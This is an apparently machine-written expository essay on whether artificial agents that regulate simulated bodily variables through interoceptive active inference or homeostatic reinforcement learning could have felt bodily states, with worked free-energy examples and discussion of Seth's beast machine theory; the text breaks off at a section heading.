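# Interoceptive active inference and homeostatic reinforcement learning as routes to felt bodily states in artificial agents

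## Bodily regulation, feeling and the two kinds of model

Interoceptive active inference and homeostatic reinforcement learning are two computational frameworks for agents that regulate internal variables, such as stored energy or temperature. Both grew out of attempts to describe how animals regulate their bodies, and researchers have since used them to build simulated agents and some robots. An interoceptive active inference agent has a probabilistic model of its own bodily signals and acts so that the signals match the model's predictions. A homeostatic reinforcement learning agent receives reward when its internal variables move towards their target values. Some theories of consciousness attribute feelings such as hunger, breathlessness and the sense of being alive to how the brain predicts and regulates the body. If one of those theories is right, an artificial agent that did the same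 might also feel something.

A robot can regulate itself to some extent without anything that looks like feeling. The robot in *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018) has two internal variables, battery charge and temperature, and fails if the charge falls too low or the temperature climbs too high. Charge starts at 5.0 units and temperature at 10.0. When the charge drops below a threshold of 2.5, an output of the controller switches from 0 to 1 (temperature has its own threshold), and the robot leaves its current lamp for another one. In principle, it can keep moving back and forth between lamps indefinitely. Both readings come from simulated sensors, because letting a real battery run flat might have caused the loss of experimental data.

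It is hard to believe that this robot is hungry when the output switches, but it is also surprisingly hard to say what a designer would have to add before it felt hungry or cold. More needs might help. *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* (Guerrero-Rosado, Amil and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, modelled on desert lizards, that regulates its temperature by moving to suitable ground and has to balance this against energy, hydration, security and mating. It did better than a control agent without "interoceptive awareness", but awareness there presumably means that internal readings reach the controller, which is already true of the robot with the lamps. Other candidates are learning, a model of the body's signals, a body that can be damaged, and life. Assessing any of them requires a vocabulary that distinguishes regulating from feeling.

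### The vocabulary of regulation

*Homeostasis* means keeping bodily variables within the range that survival requires, and a *setpoint* is the value of a variable that regulation aims at. *Allostasis* is regulation before the need arises. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates the difference with a cow. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat, so the body responds only after an error has occurred. But when ice-cold air is driven past the cow, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body responds before there is an error to correct.

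"Allostasis" is useful as a separate term because it involves anticipation, but its usage varies. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2015), defines it as the process of achieving homeostasis, so going to find something sweet when blood sugar is low already counts. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* places homeostasis and allostasis on a continuum of flexibility. Blood oxygen has to stay within tight limits whatever the animal is doing, while the best level of blood pressure depends on context.

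*Interoception* is sensing the condition of one's own body from within. *Interoception and Mental Health* (Khalsa, Adolphs and colleagues, 2018) defines it to include interpreting and integrating the body's signals as well as receiving them. Interoception does not imply consciousness, and most interoceptive processing in humans is unconscious. A *felt bodily state*, by contrast, is a bodily condition that there is something it is like to be in, such as feeling thirsty. *Valence* is the good or bad quality of a feeling, such as the unpleasantness of thirst or the pleasantness of the first mouthful of water.

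### Need, detection, behaviour and feeling

Ordinary hunger combines a bodily need, the detection of that need, behaviour that relieves it, and a feeling, but these can occur separately. A pilot at high altitude can be dangerously short of oxygen and feel fine. People get hungry at their usual mealtimes even when the nutrients in their blood have not dropped. Autonomic reflexes detect and correct deviations in blood pressure all day, and hardly anyone notices. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, add that reflexes are not enough in a complex environment, where an animal must also seek out what it needs, so the behaviour that relieves a need may be long and indirect.

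In a robot the joints are visible, since somebody had to build each part. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, gave a small humanoid robot two variables, energy and hydration, each running from 0 to 100 with the setpoint at 100. The need is the deficit, the distance below 100. Each deficit grows by 0.1 every quarter of a second, so a robot that starts with both at 20 and finds nothing "dies" after three minutes and twenty seconds. Red balls are food and green balls are drink, and every bite takes 10 off the corresponding deficit. Detection feeds into a quantity that Lewis and Cañamero call a motivation:

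$$\text{motivation} = \text{deficit} + \text{deficit} \times \alpha \times \text{cue},$$

where the cue is the apparent size of the nearest suitable ball and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the sight of it counts. Because the deficit multiplies the cue, a fully fed robot is indifferent to food however large it looms. The motivations then compete for control of the legs, head and hand. Their names are "hunger" and "thirst", but what the names pick out is the output of the equation. Need, detection and behaviour are all there in the architecture, and one can explain everything the robot does without mentioning a feeling. Of course, someone might say the same of a sufficiently detailed account of a rat.

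### Learning from reward and inferring causes

A reinforcement learning agent finds out by trial and error what to do. At each step it is in some *state* $s$ (where it is, how much charge it has left), takes an *action* $a$, receives a number, the *reward* $r$, and arrives in a new state $s'$. Its *policy* is the rule, often a probabilistic one, that selects an action in each state, and learning changes the policy so as to collect more reward over time. Later rewards count for less. *Discounting* multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 three steps off is worth 7.29 now. Many such agents keep an estimate $V(s)$ of the discounted reward they can expect from a state onwards, and correct it by the *reward prediction error*

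$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

If the agent expected a reward of 5 and received 10, with no further reward to come, $\delta$ is 5 and the estimate goes up. After enough repetitions, the agent expects 10 and the error shrinks to zero.

This scheme does not specify what is rewarding. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in standard practice the designer decides this beforehand. Classical models of homeostasis do specify what is good for the animal, because they start from a setpoint. But Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, object that these models do not explain how a command like "go eat" becomes a strategy for finding food in an uncertain world. Homeostatic reinforcement learning addresses both problems by defining reward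 as the reduction of *drive*, a single number for how far all the internal variables are from their setpoints.

An inferring agent begins with a different problem: it has signals and must work out what is causing them. Its *generative model* is a probability distribution over observations $o$ and hidden causes $c$ together,

$$p(o, c) = p(o \mid c)\, p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the *prior*, the probability the agent gives each cause before the signal arrives, and $p(o \mid c)$ is how probable each signal would be given that cause. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the signal into a revised estimate. The *prediction error* is the difference between the predicted signal and the signal received, and *precision*, the inverse of the variance, determines how far the error moves the estimate. Suppose the prior puts body temperature at 37°C and a sensor reads 39°C. With bell-shaped distributions of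 equal precision the estimate moves to 38°C. If the sensor is three times as precise as the prior, it moves to 38.5°C.

The error can also go away because the body sweats until the sensor reads 37°C. Seth uses the term active inference only for this route, in which action changes the signal, and calls revising the estimate perceptual inference. The broader framework called *active inference* covers both. To act instead of revising its estimate, the agent has to keep expecting 37°C and temporarily give little weight to the evidence against it. A setpoint in such an agent is thus an expectation that it does not readily give up. More elaborate versions compare whole plans of action using a score called expected free energy. Seth proposes that bodily feelings are themselves predictions that serve regulation.

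Homeostatic reinforcement learning and interoceptive active inference both use "prediction errors", but the term means something different in each. A reward prediction error, used in homeostatic reinforcement learning, has valence built in, because its sign shows whether things went better or worse than expected. In interoceptive active inference, a sensory prediction error of two degrees is only a difference between the predicted and sensed temperature. Whether it is bad for the agent depends on what else the agent expects of its body.

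### Regulators and models

The two frameworks have common origins. The French physiologist Claude Bernard observed in 1878 that the body's internal environment was essential to survival, and in the 1920s the American physiologist Walter Cannon named its regulation homeostasis. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, turned the idea into a theory of machines. He proposed that an organism has *essential variables*, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, that must stay within limits. Ordinary feedback, like that of a thermostat, keeps them there. If it fails, a further layer of feedback changes the system's connections until the variables are back within bounds. Ashby's "homeostat", four linked units with metal needles in troughs of water, made these changes at random and stopped when it reached a stable arrangement. This is a crude form of trial and error controlled by internal variables, and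 it can reasonably be compared to reinforcement learning.

The inferential side draws more on Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem. The title of their paper asserts that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. When the system is in state $s$ and the regulator responds with $r$, the two together determine an outcome $z$. The regulator is optimal when it makes the entropy $H(Z)$ of the outcomes, a measure of their scatter, as small as possible. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must lead to the same outcome, because if they led to two, shifting some probability towards the likelier one would reduce the entropy further. We can therefore keep only one response for each state without changing the entropy, which makes the regulator's behaviour a function $h: S \to R$ from the system's states to the regulator's responses.

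In the theorem, "model" means only that function, so a thermostat that switches on whenever the room is cold has one. Conant and Ashby also concede that the result covers only the simplest optimal regulators, since needlessly complex ones might do equally well without being models. Low scatter is an odd criterion of success for a body, because a regulator that reliably held the cow at a lethal temperature would fully meet it.

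Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a result that does cover every good regulator, though with another notion of model. Take an agent with possible states $X$ in an environment with possible states $Y$, and mark some pairs $(x, y)$ as good, for example all those in which the agent's temperature is safe. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ of good pairs that agent and environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then read each state $x$ of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that $R$ pairs with it,

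$$\psi(x) = \{\, y \in Y : (x, y) \in R \,\},$$

and Virgo and colleagues show that beliefs assigned in this way change consistently as signals come in. This holds even when the thing the agent regulates is its own body, in which case the model is still a model of the environment.

However, the beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent, and they may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has one state and does its job by existing. Under the theorem, an observer can credit it with a single belief about the world that never changes. At the other extreme, the beliefs attributed to a detective who eliminates suspects one by one track what the detective finds out. This is awkward for theories that tie feeling to a model of the body, because a successful regulator can nearly always be described as having some model. Such a theory also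 has to specify which variables the model covers and what it does inside the agent.

### Three senses of "qualify"

The question of whether an artificial agent qualifies as a candidate for felt bodily states is similarly imprecise, because "qualifies" has at least three meanings.

An agent qualifies *by description* if it fits a particular theory's functional description of a feeling system. For example, if the theory requires a generative model of interoceptive signals, along with actions that reduce the model's prediction errors, one checks whether the agent has both. The result depends on the theory, and if the description is loose enough, even a simple object such as a doorstop would qualify.

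An agent qualifies *by role* if it has a state that does what a feeling does in an animal. Lewis and Cañamero's robot, for example, has a simulated "pleasure hormone". In the basic version, the robot releases the hormone when a deficit begins to fall, as when it starts to eat. The hormone raises $\alpha$, which makes the robot respond more strongly to food in view, so it tends to keep eating. In another version, eating or drinking releases extra hormone whatever the nutritional value. When one resource was scarce, tying this extra pleasure to that resource improved the robot's viability, although Lewis and Cañamero note that such a robot could also find something very pleasurable that did it little good. The hormone does part of the job of pleasure, and can even go wrong as pleasure does in animals, without any generative model of the body. An agent can therefore qualify to some degree by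 role without meeting a predictive theory's description. A one-variable thermostat written in the mathematics of active inference would meet such a description but not qualify by role.

An agent qualifies *by feeling* if there is something it is like for it to be low on energy or too cold. Lewis and Cañamero measured how well their robots managed their deficits, but no score of that kind could settle whether the robots felt them. Functionalists hold that a state that plays the whole role of hunger, in enough detail, is hunger, so for them an agent with such a state would also qualify by feeling. Those who think feeling requires a living body deny this. On either view, inferring feeling from description or role requires a premise about what feeling is, and the agent's performance does not supply one.

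## Seth's theory that bodily feelings are predictions serving regulation

Anil Seth's "beast machine" theory supplies such a premise. Seth holds that a feeling such as fear is the brain's perception of its own body's condition. The brain constructs this perception from predictions, which it makes mainly to keep the body within safe limits. The name comes from Descartes, who thought non-human animals were beast machines, flesh automata without rational minds and therefore without conscious selves. Seth argues instead that people are conscious selves because they are beast machines too.

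An early version of the theory appeared in Seth's *Interoceptive inference, emotion, and the embodied self* (2013), which describes emotions as arising from generative models of the causes of interoceptive signals. It builds on two older ideas. In the nineteenth century, William James and Carl Lange argued that an emotion is the perception of a change in the body, so that being afraid of a bear is largely a matter of perceiving one's own pounding heart. Appraisal theories added that the person also has to interpret the change, since climbing stairs can make the heart pound too. In *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* (2016), Seth and Friston treat perception and interpretation as one process, in which the brain revises guesses at many levels together, with no sharp line between cognitive and non-cognitive guesses.

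The brain guesses about the body in the same way as it does in vision. What a person consciously perceives, whether a tree or a queasy stomach, is the brain's current best guess at the cause of its signals. Seth calls this a "controlled hallucination" because the brain's predictions supply the content and the signals constrain it.

Barrett and Simmons (2015), in *Interoceptive predictions in the brain*, reached a similar view from anatomy. In their Embodied Predictive Interoception Coding model, a bodily feeling may largely start in the brain, as a prediction of the body's state. Signals from the internal organs then constrain this prediction. The predictions would come from visceromotor cortex, the regions that help control those organs. These regions lack a well-formed fourth layer, which is a target for ascending prediction errors elsewhere in the cortex, so they are arguably better suited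 to sending predictions than to receiving corrections.

The anatomy is suggestive, but Seth and Friston acknowledged in 2016 that direct evidence for or against interoceptive predictions was still lacking. They said that if the theory is right, signals descending from visceromotor cortex should carry predictions, signals ascending to it should carry prediction errors, and the content of an emotion should depend mainly on the predictions. Brain imaging fine enough to separate cortical layers might distinguish the two kinds of signal.

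### Finding out and controlling

Seth's predictive account of the brain gives the body a special place because it treats predictions about the body as a means of regulating it. Hohwy and Michael, in *Why should any body have a self*, use much the same mathematics but conclude that the body is "nothing special", just one of the many causes that a brain must model to make sense of its input.

*Inference to the Best Prediction*, Seth's 2015 reply to the philosopher Wanja Wiese, distinguishes *epistemic inference*, which aims to find out what is causing a signal, from *instrumental inference*, which aims to control it. Both can involve action. Someone who turns a coffee cup round to see the handle is acting to learn. Catching a cricket ball is an act of control, as Seth explains in a Nautilus adaptation of his book *Being You* (2021). Expert fielders keep moving so that the angle of their gaze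 to the ball increases at a steadily decreasing rate, and anyone who manages this will intercept the ball. They are controlling how the ball looks to them, without working out where it will land.

Seth thinks that inside the body, control matters far more than discovery. Exploration is also risky there. Seth and Friston remark that one does not want to raise one's blood pressure to a dangerous level just to see whether it can return to normal. Control still depends on discovery, though, because a regulator with a very inaccurate model of the body will regulate it badly.

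Seth and Friston explain how predictions could control the body by borrowing a mechanism from an account of movement. On this account, the brain raises an arm by predicting the sensations of a raised arm. The prediction travels down to the spinal cord, where reflexes contract the muscles until the actual sensations match, so the prediction serves as a motor command. Interoceptive predictions would act in the same way on the autonomic reflexes, which control the blood vessels and internal organs. When someone blushes with embarrassment, for example, the brain would predict what blushing feels like from inside, and the reflexes would widen the blood vessels until the sensations matched.

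A prior belief about the body can therefore serve as a setpoint. The brain can move this setpoint when needed by changing its predictions. For example, blood pressure rises briefly when a person stands up, to prevent fainting.

### A cold body in numbers

Suppose that an agent's prior puts its body temperature at 37°C, while a sensor reads 36°C. The prior has a precision of 3 and the reading a precision of 1. Call the reading $o$ and the agent's guess at its temperature $\mu$. Active inference minimises *free energy*, a computable upper bound on *surprise*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of an observation. With bell-shaped distributions, and leaving out constant terms, free energy is half the sum of the squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision:

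$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,1 \times (o - \mu)^2 + 3 \times (\mu - 37)^2\,\right].$$

If the agent simply goes on guessing 37, the second error is zero, the first is one degree, and $F$ is 0.5. Perception changes the guess and leaves the reading alone. The guess that makes $F$ smallest is the average of reading and prior, with the precisions as weights:

$$\mu = \frac{1 \times 36 + 3 \times 37}{1 + 3} = 36.75.$$

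The guess is now 0.75 above the reading and 0.25 below the prior, so

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2\,\right] = 0.375.$$

Perception can't reduce the prediction error any further, because moving the estimate closer to the reading would add more error relative to the prior than it would remove relative to the reading. It also hasn't warmed the body.

The agent can also lower $F$ by acting to change the sensor reading. If it shivers until the sensor reads 36.5°C, its best guess rises to 36.875°C and $F$ drops to about 0.094. When the sensor reads 37°C, the reading, guess and prior all agree and $F$ is 0. Revising the guess removed a quarter of the original 0.5, and warming the body removed the rest.

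Two shortcuts would also bring $F$ to zero without making the body any warmer. The agent could learn a new prior of 36°C, or hold something hot against the sensor. According to perceptual control theory, an older tradition on which Seth and Friston draw, control systems "control what they *sense*, not what they *do*", and an agent with a warm sensor and a cold body would still be controlling what it senses. The example therefore depends on a prior that is hard to relearn and a sensor that is hard to fool. Animals presumably have both because those without them died out.

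### Why fear has no shape

So far the theory covers only regulation. The one-variable agent in the example carries out instrumental inference, but that is no reason to think it feels cold. Seth connects regulation to feeling by explaining why experiences differ in character. Fear and joy are very different, but they are more like each other than either is like seeing something. He proposes that the character of a perception depends on the kind of prediction underlying it as well as on what the prediction is about.

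In Seth's theory, a coffee cup looks solid, with a far side, because the brain predicts what would come into view if one turned it. An emotion doesn't seem solid in this way because the predictions behind it concern how various actions would affect the body's essential variables. The person therefore experiences how well or badly things are going and are likely to go. Fear of an approaching bear is a perception of one's body in the presence of the bear, and it sets off whatever actions the brain predicts will keep the body safe. These include outward actions, such as running, and inward ones, such as a faster heartbeat.

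The explanation is attractive but seems incomplete. A fielder's predictions about a cricket ball are also for control, and Seth suggests that the fielder perceives something like the ball's "catchability". Yet the ball still looks like a ball, at some distance, and catchability does not feel good or bad in the way that fear or relief does. Seth could reply that fielding mixes both kinds of prediction. Even so, prediction for control does not seem to be enough for valence, which must come at least partly from what the agent controls, namely variables on which its survival depends. The abstract of Seth's RIKEN lecture *From real problems to beast machines* describes consciousness as emerging from systems that "care intrinsically about their own existence", but it is hard to explain what caring is without appealing to valence again.

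Interoceptive experience may lack shape for a separate reason. In the 2015 reply, Seth argues that we experience something as an object when the brain has a rich set of predictions about how the signals would change as we act. This is true of a tomato but not of a clear blue sky or the smell of sea air, because we can do little to alter those signals apart from looking away or leaving. We cannot move around our own stomachs either, so interoceptive experience might lack shape even if its only function were to inform. Seth also asks in the reply what would correspond to objecthood in interoceptive experience, but leaves the question open.

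In *Being a beast machine*, Seth and Tsakiris (2018) extend the account from emotions to the experience of being a body. They use this account, which they call "instrumental interoceptive inference", to explain why the bodily self does not seem like an object and why it seems stable over time. In the temperature example, the guess fell by only a quarter of a degree when the reading fell by one degree, which suggests how this stability might arise. An agent with firm expectations about its body will perceive it as steadier than it is, and if the agent also acts on those expectations, its body will in fact stay fairly steady.

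Seth proposes that a formless feeling of simply being alive lies beneath the emotions. Unlike fear, which is usually fear of something, this feeling concerns only the body's present and future condition. The *Being You* adaptation calls it the true ground state of conscious selfhood. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the fullest recent statement of the theory, Seth introduces the ground state more cautiously, with a "perhaps".

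### Beliefs that do the work of desires

In the temperature example, 37 is both the temperature the agent expects and the temperature it tries to bring about. We usually distinguish beliefs from goals. A person can want to be warm while knowing that they are cold, and it is not obvious that one state can be both a belief and a goal.

The philosopher Colin Klein presses the point with the "dark room problem". An agent that only wanted to reduce prediction error could find a dark, silent room, predict darkness and silence, and stay there forever. Defenders of the beast machine can reply that hunger would drive it out, because its blood sugar would fall below the predicted level and the error would grow until it ate. This reply works only if the agent gets used to the dark but never to the hunger, so something has to keep its bodily expectations fixed while the others adapt. In *What do predictive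 coders want*, Klein (2018) argues that attempts to solve the problem with predictive coding architectures are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. He thinks the free energy principle, the more general theory from which Friston derives active inference, might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of the world. He allows that real systems could embody motivation in various ways compatible with the principle. If so, the principle alone does not explain how any particular agent comes to want something.

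If a goal also serves as a belief, it should distort the agent's knowledge of its own body. If the sensor in the example is accurate, the agent's temperature is 36°C, but it guesses 36.75°C. A firmer goal makes the error larger, and with a prior precision of 99 the guess rises to 36.99°C. The more strongly the agent is committed to being warm, the more convinced it is that it is already warm. If the agent feels its best guess, it should therefore feel fine even when it is too cold.

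Seth and Friston's account of precision offers a reply. To act on an expectation, an agent must briefly give little weight to the evidence against it. Just before an arm moves, for instance, the brain lowers the precision of accurate signals that the arm is still at rest, which is called *sensory attenuation*. Seth cites evidence that this attenuation occurs during self-generated movements. On this view, the misjudgement is real but brief, and action depends on it. Similarly, when blood sugar is low, the brain can treat the interoceptive errors as precise, in which case reflexes release stored glucose. Or it can lower their precision and let predictions of movement take over, so that the person gets up and makes a meal.

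In an agent this simple, attenuation protects the goal but makes the agent's guess less accurate and weakens its incentive to warm itself. Suppose the precision of the cold agent's reading drops from 1 to 0.1. The guess rises to about 36.97°C, further from the true temperature. The rate at which free energy falls as the reading rises, which gives the agent its incentive to act, drops from 0.75 to about 0.10. This rate equals the precision of the reading times the gap between reading and guess.

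The reply requires a system with several levels, in which a low-level reflex keeps responding to the full error while the higher levels temporarily disregard it. Seth and Friston describe movement in roughly this way, with the spinal cord cancelling the errors that drive the muscles. Whether the brain divides the work similarly for temperature or blood sugar is an empirical question. In 2015 Seth listed as an open question how precision sets the balance between representing the body and controlling it.

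The balance may sometimes fail. Seth and Friston discuss a speculative account of depression in which illness makes the body's signals noisy, so the brain relies more on its priors. Regulation then gets worse, and the prediction errors become larger and less reliable. This makes the brain rely on its priors still more, until fatigue sets in and depression begins. If this account is right, some people do misjudge their bodies in much the way the objection describes.

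Other philosophers have defended the idea that predictions can motivate. Andy Clark argues in *Beyond desire* (2020) that desires are webs of prior "beliefs", some of which can bring about actions, and accepts that a single construct then serves as both belief and desire. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, see promise in the idea that the brain gives some predictions priority over others. A solution to the dark room problem has to explain this priority, because hunger needs to take priority over darkness. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, respond to the worry that the mathematics has no term for desire, and begin by distinguishing different formulations of active inference. In models that compare plans, a designer can store the preferred temperature separately from the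 estimate of the current one, so the agent can correctly estimate that it is at 36°C while seeking 37°C. That removes the misjudgement, but the stored preference then looks a lot like a desire.

Seth's account of feeling also needs some separation of this kind, because cold people generally feel cold. Seth and Friston expect the content of an emotion to depend mainly on predictions and only secondarily on errors, which counts against identifying the unpleasantness with the 0.375 of free energy that perception could not remove. *Being You* offers a better answer, in which the feeling reflects predictions about what would happen to the body under different courses of action. An agent could then have a reassuring estimate of its current temperature and an alarming prediction about the next hour. The agent in the example predicts nothing about the next hour, so on this answer it lacks what would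 make its state feel bad.

### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Seth aims to explain the properties of consciousness, such as the valence of emotions and the apparent stability of the bodily self, in terms of mechanisms. He calls this the "real problem" of consciousness. As such explanations accumulate, the mystery of how experience relates to matter might dissolve, much as the mystery of life did when biologists learned to explain what living things do. Success would explain why feelings are the way they are in creatures that have them, but it would not by itself establish which creatures those are.

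Seth does not claim that predictive regulation is sufficient for feeling. Seth's 2025 article describes single cells as continuously maintaining themselves, but it does not endorse the view that all living things are conscious. It sets aside what distinguishes the conscious ones, suggesting only that some forms of life may not need to integrate many kinds of bodily and environmental signals to survive. Seth and Friston had earlier speculated that conscious experience is associated with expectations high in the brain's hierarchy, but they left open what makes an interoceptive prediction conscious. *From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* makes this gap its main objection, since anticipatory regulation continues during dreamless sleep.

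Seth makes a weaker and a stronger claim about consciousness and life, and only the stronger one makes predictive regulation necessary for feeling. The weaker claim, which Seth considers the easiest to defend, is that human experience can only be understood in light of our nature as living, self-sustaining organisms. This claim is about humans, so a machine might still feel something for different reasons. The stronger claim is that consciousness itself depends on its living basis, and that one can, "in the limit", think of every conscious experience as serving the regulation of the body. On this claim, predictive regulation is necessary for feeling but has to occur in something alive, so an artificial agent that regulated itself by instrumental inference would meet one condition and could still feel nothing.

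## How an agent regulates simulated needs by active inference

The cold agent that shivers to get back to 37°C regulates one variable with one response. Animals have several needs and can rarely meet two at once, so they also have to decide which is most urgent and plan ahead. Researchers have simulated active inference agents that do this with invented needs, some in small grids containing food and water. These agents are simple enough that we can describe almost exactly what happens inside them when they are "thirsty".

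### Three ways to control a temperature

The simplest agents do not plan at all. In 2022 Tschantz and colleagues simulated three controllers for body temperature, each with a different generative model. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, summarise what happened. (Seth is an author of both papers.)

The *homeostatic* controller is a predictive coding network, in which higher layers predict the activity of lower ones and receive the errors. It corrects its temperature much as the cold agent does. When Tschantz and colleagues gave its interoceptive errors the wrong precision, the agent had the wrong sensitivity to bodily changes and failed to correct them. When they made the setpoint too imprecise compared with the incoming signals, the agent revised the setpoint instead of correcting its temperature, which is the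 same shortcut as learning to expect 36°C. Whyte and colleagues suggest a link with autism, in which strong sensitivity to sensory input can go with weak autonomic responses, but a simulated temperature is weak evidence for that link.

The *allostatic* controller's model has one more link, which makes its setpoint depend on what the agent infers about its surroundings. If a cue signals that heat is coming, the setpoint shifts and the agent starts to cool itself before its temperature changes. Caria and Pezzulo call this "anticipatory cooling" in *Emotion and allostatic control*. Rather like Conant and Ashby's cow, the agent does this without comparing possible futures.

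The *goal-directed* controller adds a planner above the network. The planner predicts how each course of action would affect body temperature and favours those that keep it at the setpoint. Caria and Pezzulo give the example of a runner who packs a bottle of water before getting thirsty. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes a similar hierarchy, with sweating at the bottom and buying an umbrella near the top.

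The first two controllers need only *variational free energy*, the $F$ of the cold-body example, which depends on readings the agent already has. The runner has no reading of a thirst that has not happened yet. A planning agent therefore has to generate possible future readings from its own model, average over them, and score its plans by *expected free energy*. The simulations show that each addition to the model makes a further kind of control possible, but not that brains are organised this way.

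### From a noisy reading to an action

*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning agent built by a group based at the University of Cape Town. The agent moves around a six-by-six grid with one food tile and one water tile. Its food and water levels each run from 0 to 10 and fall by one at every step. Eating restores the food level, and drinking restores a third of the water level's range. Entering the water submerges the agent, which then loses two levels of oxygen per step. It has six levels of oxygen to lose and regains one per step on land. The agent "dies" if any level crosses its lethal boundary, so it cannot stay in the water until its thirst has gone.

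The agent has no direct access to these levels. At each step it receives one of six possible readings for each need, and a quantity $\kappa$ determines how reliable the reading is:

$$P(o \mid s) = \begin{cases} \kappa & \text{if } o \text{ is the correct reading for level } s, \\ (1-\kappa)/5 & \text{for each of the other five readings.} \end{cases}$$

Grimbly and colleagues call $\kappa$ a precision, although it is a probability, not an inverse variance. At $\kappa = 0.65$, the sensor is right 65% of the time and gives each possible wrong reading 7% of the time.

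The agent then updates its belief about each level. It first uses its model of how its body changes to predict the current level from its previous belief, for example by lowering its estimated water level by one. Then it applies Bayes' rule to the new reading. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a low and a high water level, and the reading is "low". With $\kappa = 0.65$, the probability that the level is low rises from 0.5 to $0.65/(0.65+0.07)$, or about 0.90. With $\kappa = 0.9$, it rises to 0.98.

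To choose an action, the agent goes through every possible plan for the next three steps. For each plan $\pi$ it predicts the levels and readings that would follow, and computes the expected free energy $G(\pi)$. It then picks a plan at random, with probabilities that favour low scores:

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}.$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how strongly the agent favours the better plans. It acts, the body changes, new readings arrive and the process repeats.

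The agent also learns how reliable its sensors are. For each need, it keeps a table of counts with one entry for every pairing of a reading and a level. When a reading arrives, the agent adds to that reading's counts in proportion to its belief in each level. If all the counts start at 0.1, the agent gives each of the six readings a probability of about 0.17. If it then receives the reading "low" while it is 90% sure that its level is low, it adds 0.9 to the count for that pair. Its estimate of how often a low level produces this reading rises to $(0.1 + 0.9)/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.67$. With starting counts of 10, the same experience would raise the estimate only to 0.18, so large starting counts make the model slow to change.

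An agent with completely flat counts learns nothing about its body from a reading, because every level makes that reading equally likely. The agent can start learning only because it already knows how its levels change over time and can match readings to the levels it expects.

### Two forms of expected free energy

Grimbly and colleagues define the score as the sum of two terms:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P_C(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

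Here $Q(o \mid \pi)$ is the distribution of observations that the agent predicts under the plan, and $P_C(o)$ is its *prior preference*, which gives high probability to the observations it seeks. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. The entropy $H[P(o \mid s)]$ measures how scattered the observations would be if the agent knew its true state, so ambiguity is high for plans that lead to states the agent cannot sense well.

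The risk term can be split into $-H[Q(o \mid \pi)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}[\ln P_C(o)]$. Putting this into the definition and regrouping gives the second form:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\ln P_C(o)\big]}_{\text{expected preference}} - \underbrace{\Big(H[Q(o \mid \pi)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]\Big)}_{\text{information gain}}.$$

The information gain is how much the agent expects its observations to reduce its uncertainty about its state. A plan therefore scores well if it is likely to lead to preferred observations or to reduce this uncertainty.

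A simple example is an agent with one need, which is either full or empty, and a sensor that is right 90% of the time. The agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to the reading "full". Eating would certainly make it full, while waiting would leave it full or empty with equal probability.

| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected preference | Information gain | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
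| Eat | 0 | 0.325 | −0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Wait | 0.511 | 0.325 | −1.204 | 0.368 | 0.836 |

At $\gamma = 1$ the agent eats with probability 0.63, and at $\gamma = 16$ it nearly always eats. Waiting gets some credit for information, because its result is uncertain and a reading would reduce that uncertainty. Without that credit, the score for waiting would be 1.204, and the probability of eating at $\gamma = 1$ would rise to 0.71.

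Removing terms from the score reduces it to more familiar objectives. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) derives a similar equivalence and notes that the risk term alone is the objective of KL control, an existing engineering method. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), an agent without preferences only seeks information. If the information gain is removed instead, the agent maximises expected utility, as in economics and reinforcement learning.

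The definition of expected free energy is not fully settled. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) lists four formulations in the literature and treats deriving them all from one definition as a separate problem. One version compares predicted and preferred *states*, whereas the Cape Town score compares predicted and preferred *observations*. The difference could matter for a body, because a cold agent could improve a score based on sensor readings by warming the sensor instead of itself.

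*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) distinguishes between gaining information about an agent's current state and gaining information about the parameters of its model, such as how reliable a sensor is. The October agents seek only information about their current state. They learn about their sensors from whatever readings they get, but never choose an action to learn more about them.

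### Aiming a limited budget of precision

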